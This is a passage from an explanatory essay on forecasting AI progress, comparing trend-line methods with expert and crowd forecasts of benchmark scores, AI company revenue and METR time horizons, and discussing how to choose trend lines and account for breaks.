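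*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by testing them on past results from 38 models. It then used one that predicts a model's rating in human votes from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. This method predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, at the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

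We can compare that forecast with a human one. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during that period, and the starting values here include o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

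| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
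| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd's forecast was 7 points too high and the trend method's was 6 points too high. Assuming no change from o3's score would have been 9 points too low, so neither forecast was much better. On FrontierMath, a trend line could hardly have matched the crowd's forecast, because the best score before o3 was only 2%.

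The 2025 forecasters predicted benchmark results far better than the 2022 forecasters did. But they were looking only one year ahead, and many followed AI and already expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they predicted only about half the actual AI revenue. Cotra, who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts were somewhat too high and her revenue forecast was much too low.

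Forecasters' views about the distant future had little relation to their accuracy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk.

### Why the experts erred

The tournament's forecasters underestimated spending because they expected it to stay roughly flat. One team noted that training costs had "been stuck in the $10M figure" for several years, which was true up to GPT-3. Another calculated that OpenAI's old compute trend required a run costing at least $200 million in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. This was good evidence that the old trend had failed, but a slower trend fitted to more data would have given a more accurate forecast than assuming flat spending.

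Others expected fast growth to slow because it usually does. The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The experts' forecasts to 2030 implied a range of growth rates that barely reached 1.7-fold a year, and the superforecasters' range reached only about 1.6-fold. The cross-technology hindcasts found such a slowdown, but only a slight one at long horizons.

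Guesses about companies' motives also misled forecasters. Several in the 2025 survey thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because a good hacking score would bring scrutiny. The companies published them, and the crowd's largest benchmark error, 20 points, was on Cybench.

The survey gave respondents an outdated combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's sales from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the outdated figure. The same growth from the correct total would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for less than half of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the two- or threefold trend many respondents had extrapolated.

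Some of these scores are less certain than they look because the rules were unclear. The survey asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and stronger models may not have been tested. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first recorded a best score of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the crowd's error from 6 points to nearly 13.

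### Choosing the line

Forecasting with a trend line takes judgment, because someone has to choose which line to draw. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel to forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

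At the long-run rate for METR's time horizons, a doubling every 210 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.5 hours by 31 December. At Greenblatt's estimate of the 2025 rate, a doubling every 135 days, it would grow to 5.6 hours. The panel's forecast almost exactly matched the slower trend, though its members may not have calculated it. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the panel's forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

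Over a longer period, the experts predicted slower progress than even the slow trend line. That line reaches eight hours in September 2027, but the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028, and members of the public said 2037.

Cost trends have the same difficulty. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that split water to make hydrogen, shows that defensible experience curves can produce very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. One choice is whether to assume that manufacturers learn from all production or only from production of their own type of machine. Suppose cost falls 20% each time total production doubles, the world's total doubles, and the total for one new type grows eightfold. Counting the world's total gives a 20% fall in the new type's cost, while counting only its own production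 gives three doublings and a 49% fall. The same choice determined whether French reactors seemed to get cheaper with experience.

No trend line would have predicted the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, or the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in early 2026, before the first data points appeared. People inside the companies knew what was coming. Outsiders had partial clues, such as construction plans and remarks by staff, that a line fitted to past scores cannot include.

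### Trends as the baseline

The evidence favours starting from a trend and using judgement for what the trend leaves out. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and others, 2024) describes one way to do this for technologies with too little history to fit a curve. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it needs adapting for customers, which they judge well. The researchers then look up how fast costs have fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. In tests on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the predicted cost ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. However, the tests covered only three technologies, and a wide predicted range overlaps actual costs easily.

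When a series has a usable trend, the trend gives the central forecast and its normal error, and people estimate only the chance that the pace will change. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 174 and has been rising about 14 points a year. Suppose a panel gives a 65% chance that this pace continues, a 20% chance that it doubles to 28, and a 15% chance that it drops to 6. Ignoring ordinary scatter, the record a year later would be 188, 202 or 180, respectively. The median forecast is still 188, the same as the trend's, but someone who wants to be prepared for 90% of outcomes now has to plan for a record as high as 202.

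Stating the chance of a break separately also lets others score it. If a panel gives each of ten series a 20% chance of speeding up within a year, about two should speed up. If six speed up every year, the panel's estimates are too low. One year's count is a poor test, because a single cause can affect several series at once. The median of several people's estimates will probably be better than one person's, as it was in the 2022 tournament.

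In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI, makes separate forecasts of when AI will automate coding, based on the speed-up AI gives programmers, revenue and METR's time horizon. It then combines the forecasts by weight. The speed-up gets the most weight because it is clearest what value would count as automation, although the time horizon is easier to measure. Nobody can check the weights until AI automates coding.

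The group also used data to correct a forecast it had made by judgement. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and that AI would automate coding in 2028 if that pace continued. The update also found that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months, so the 65% estimate could change.

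In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider trends in compute and investment informative, but warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They recommend watching several indicators in real time to catch sudden changes, and agreeing in advance which events should prompt a new plan, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Planners can then respond to a sudden change without having predicted its date, provided they notice it soon enough to act.
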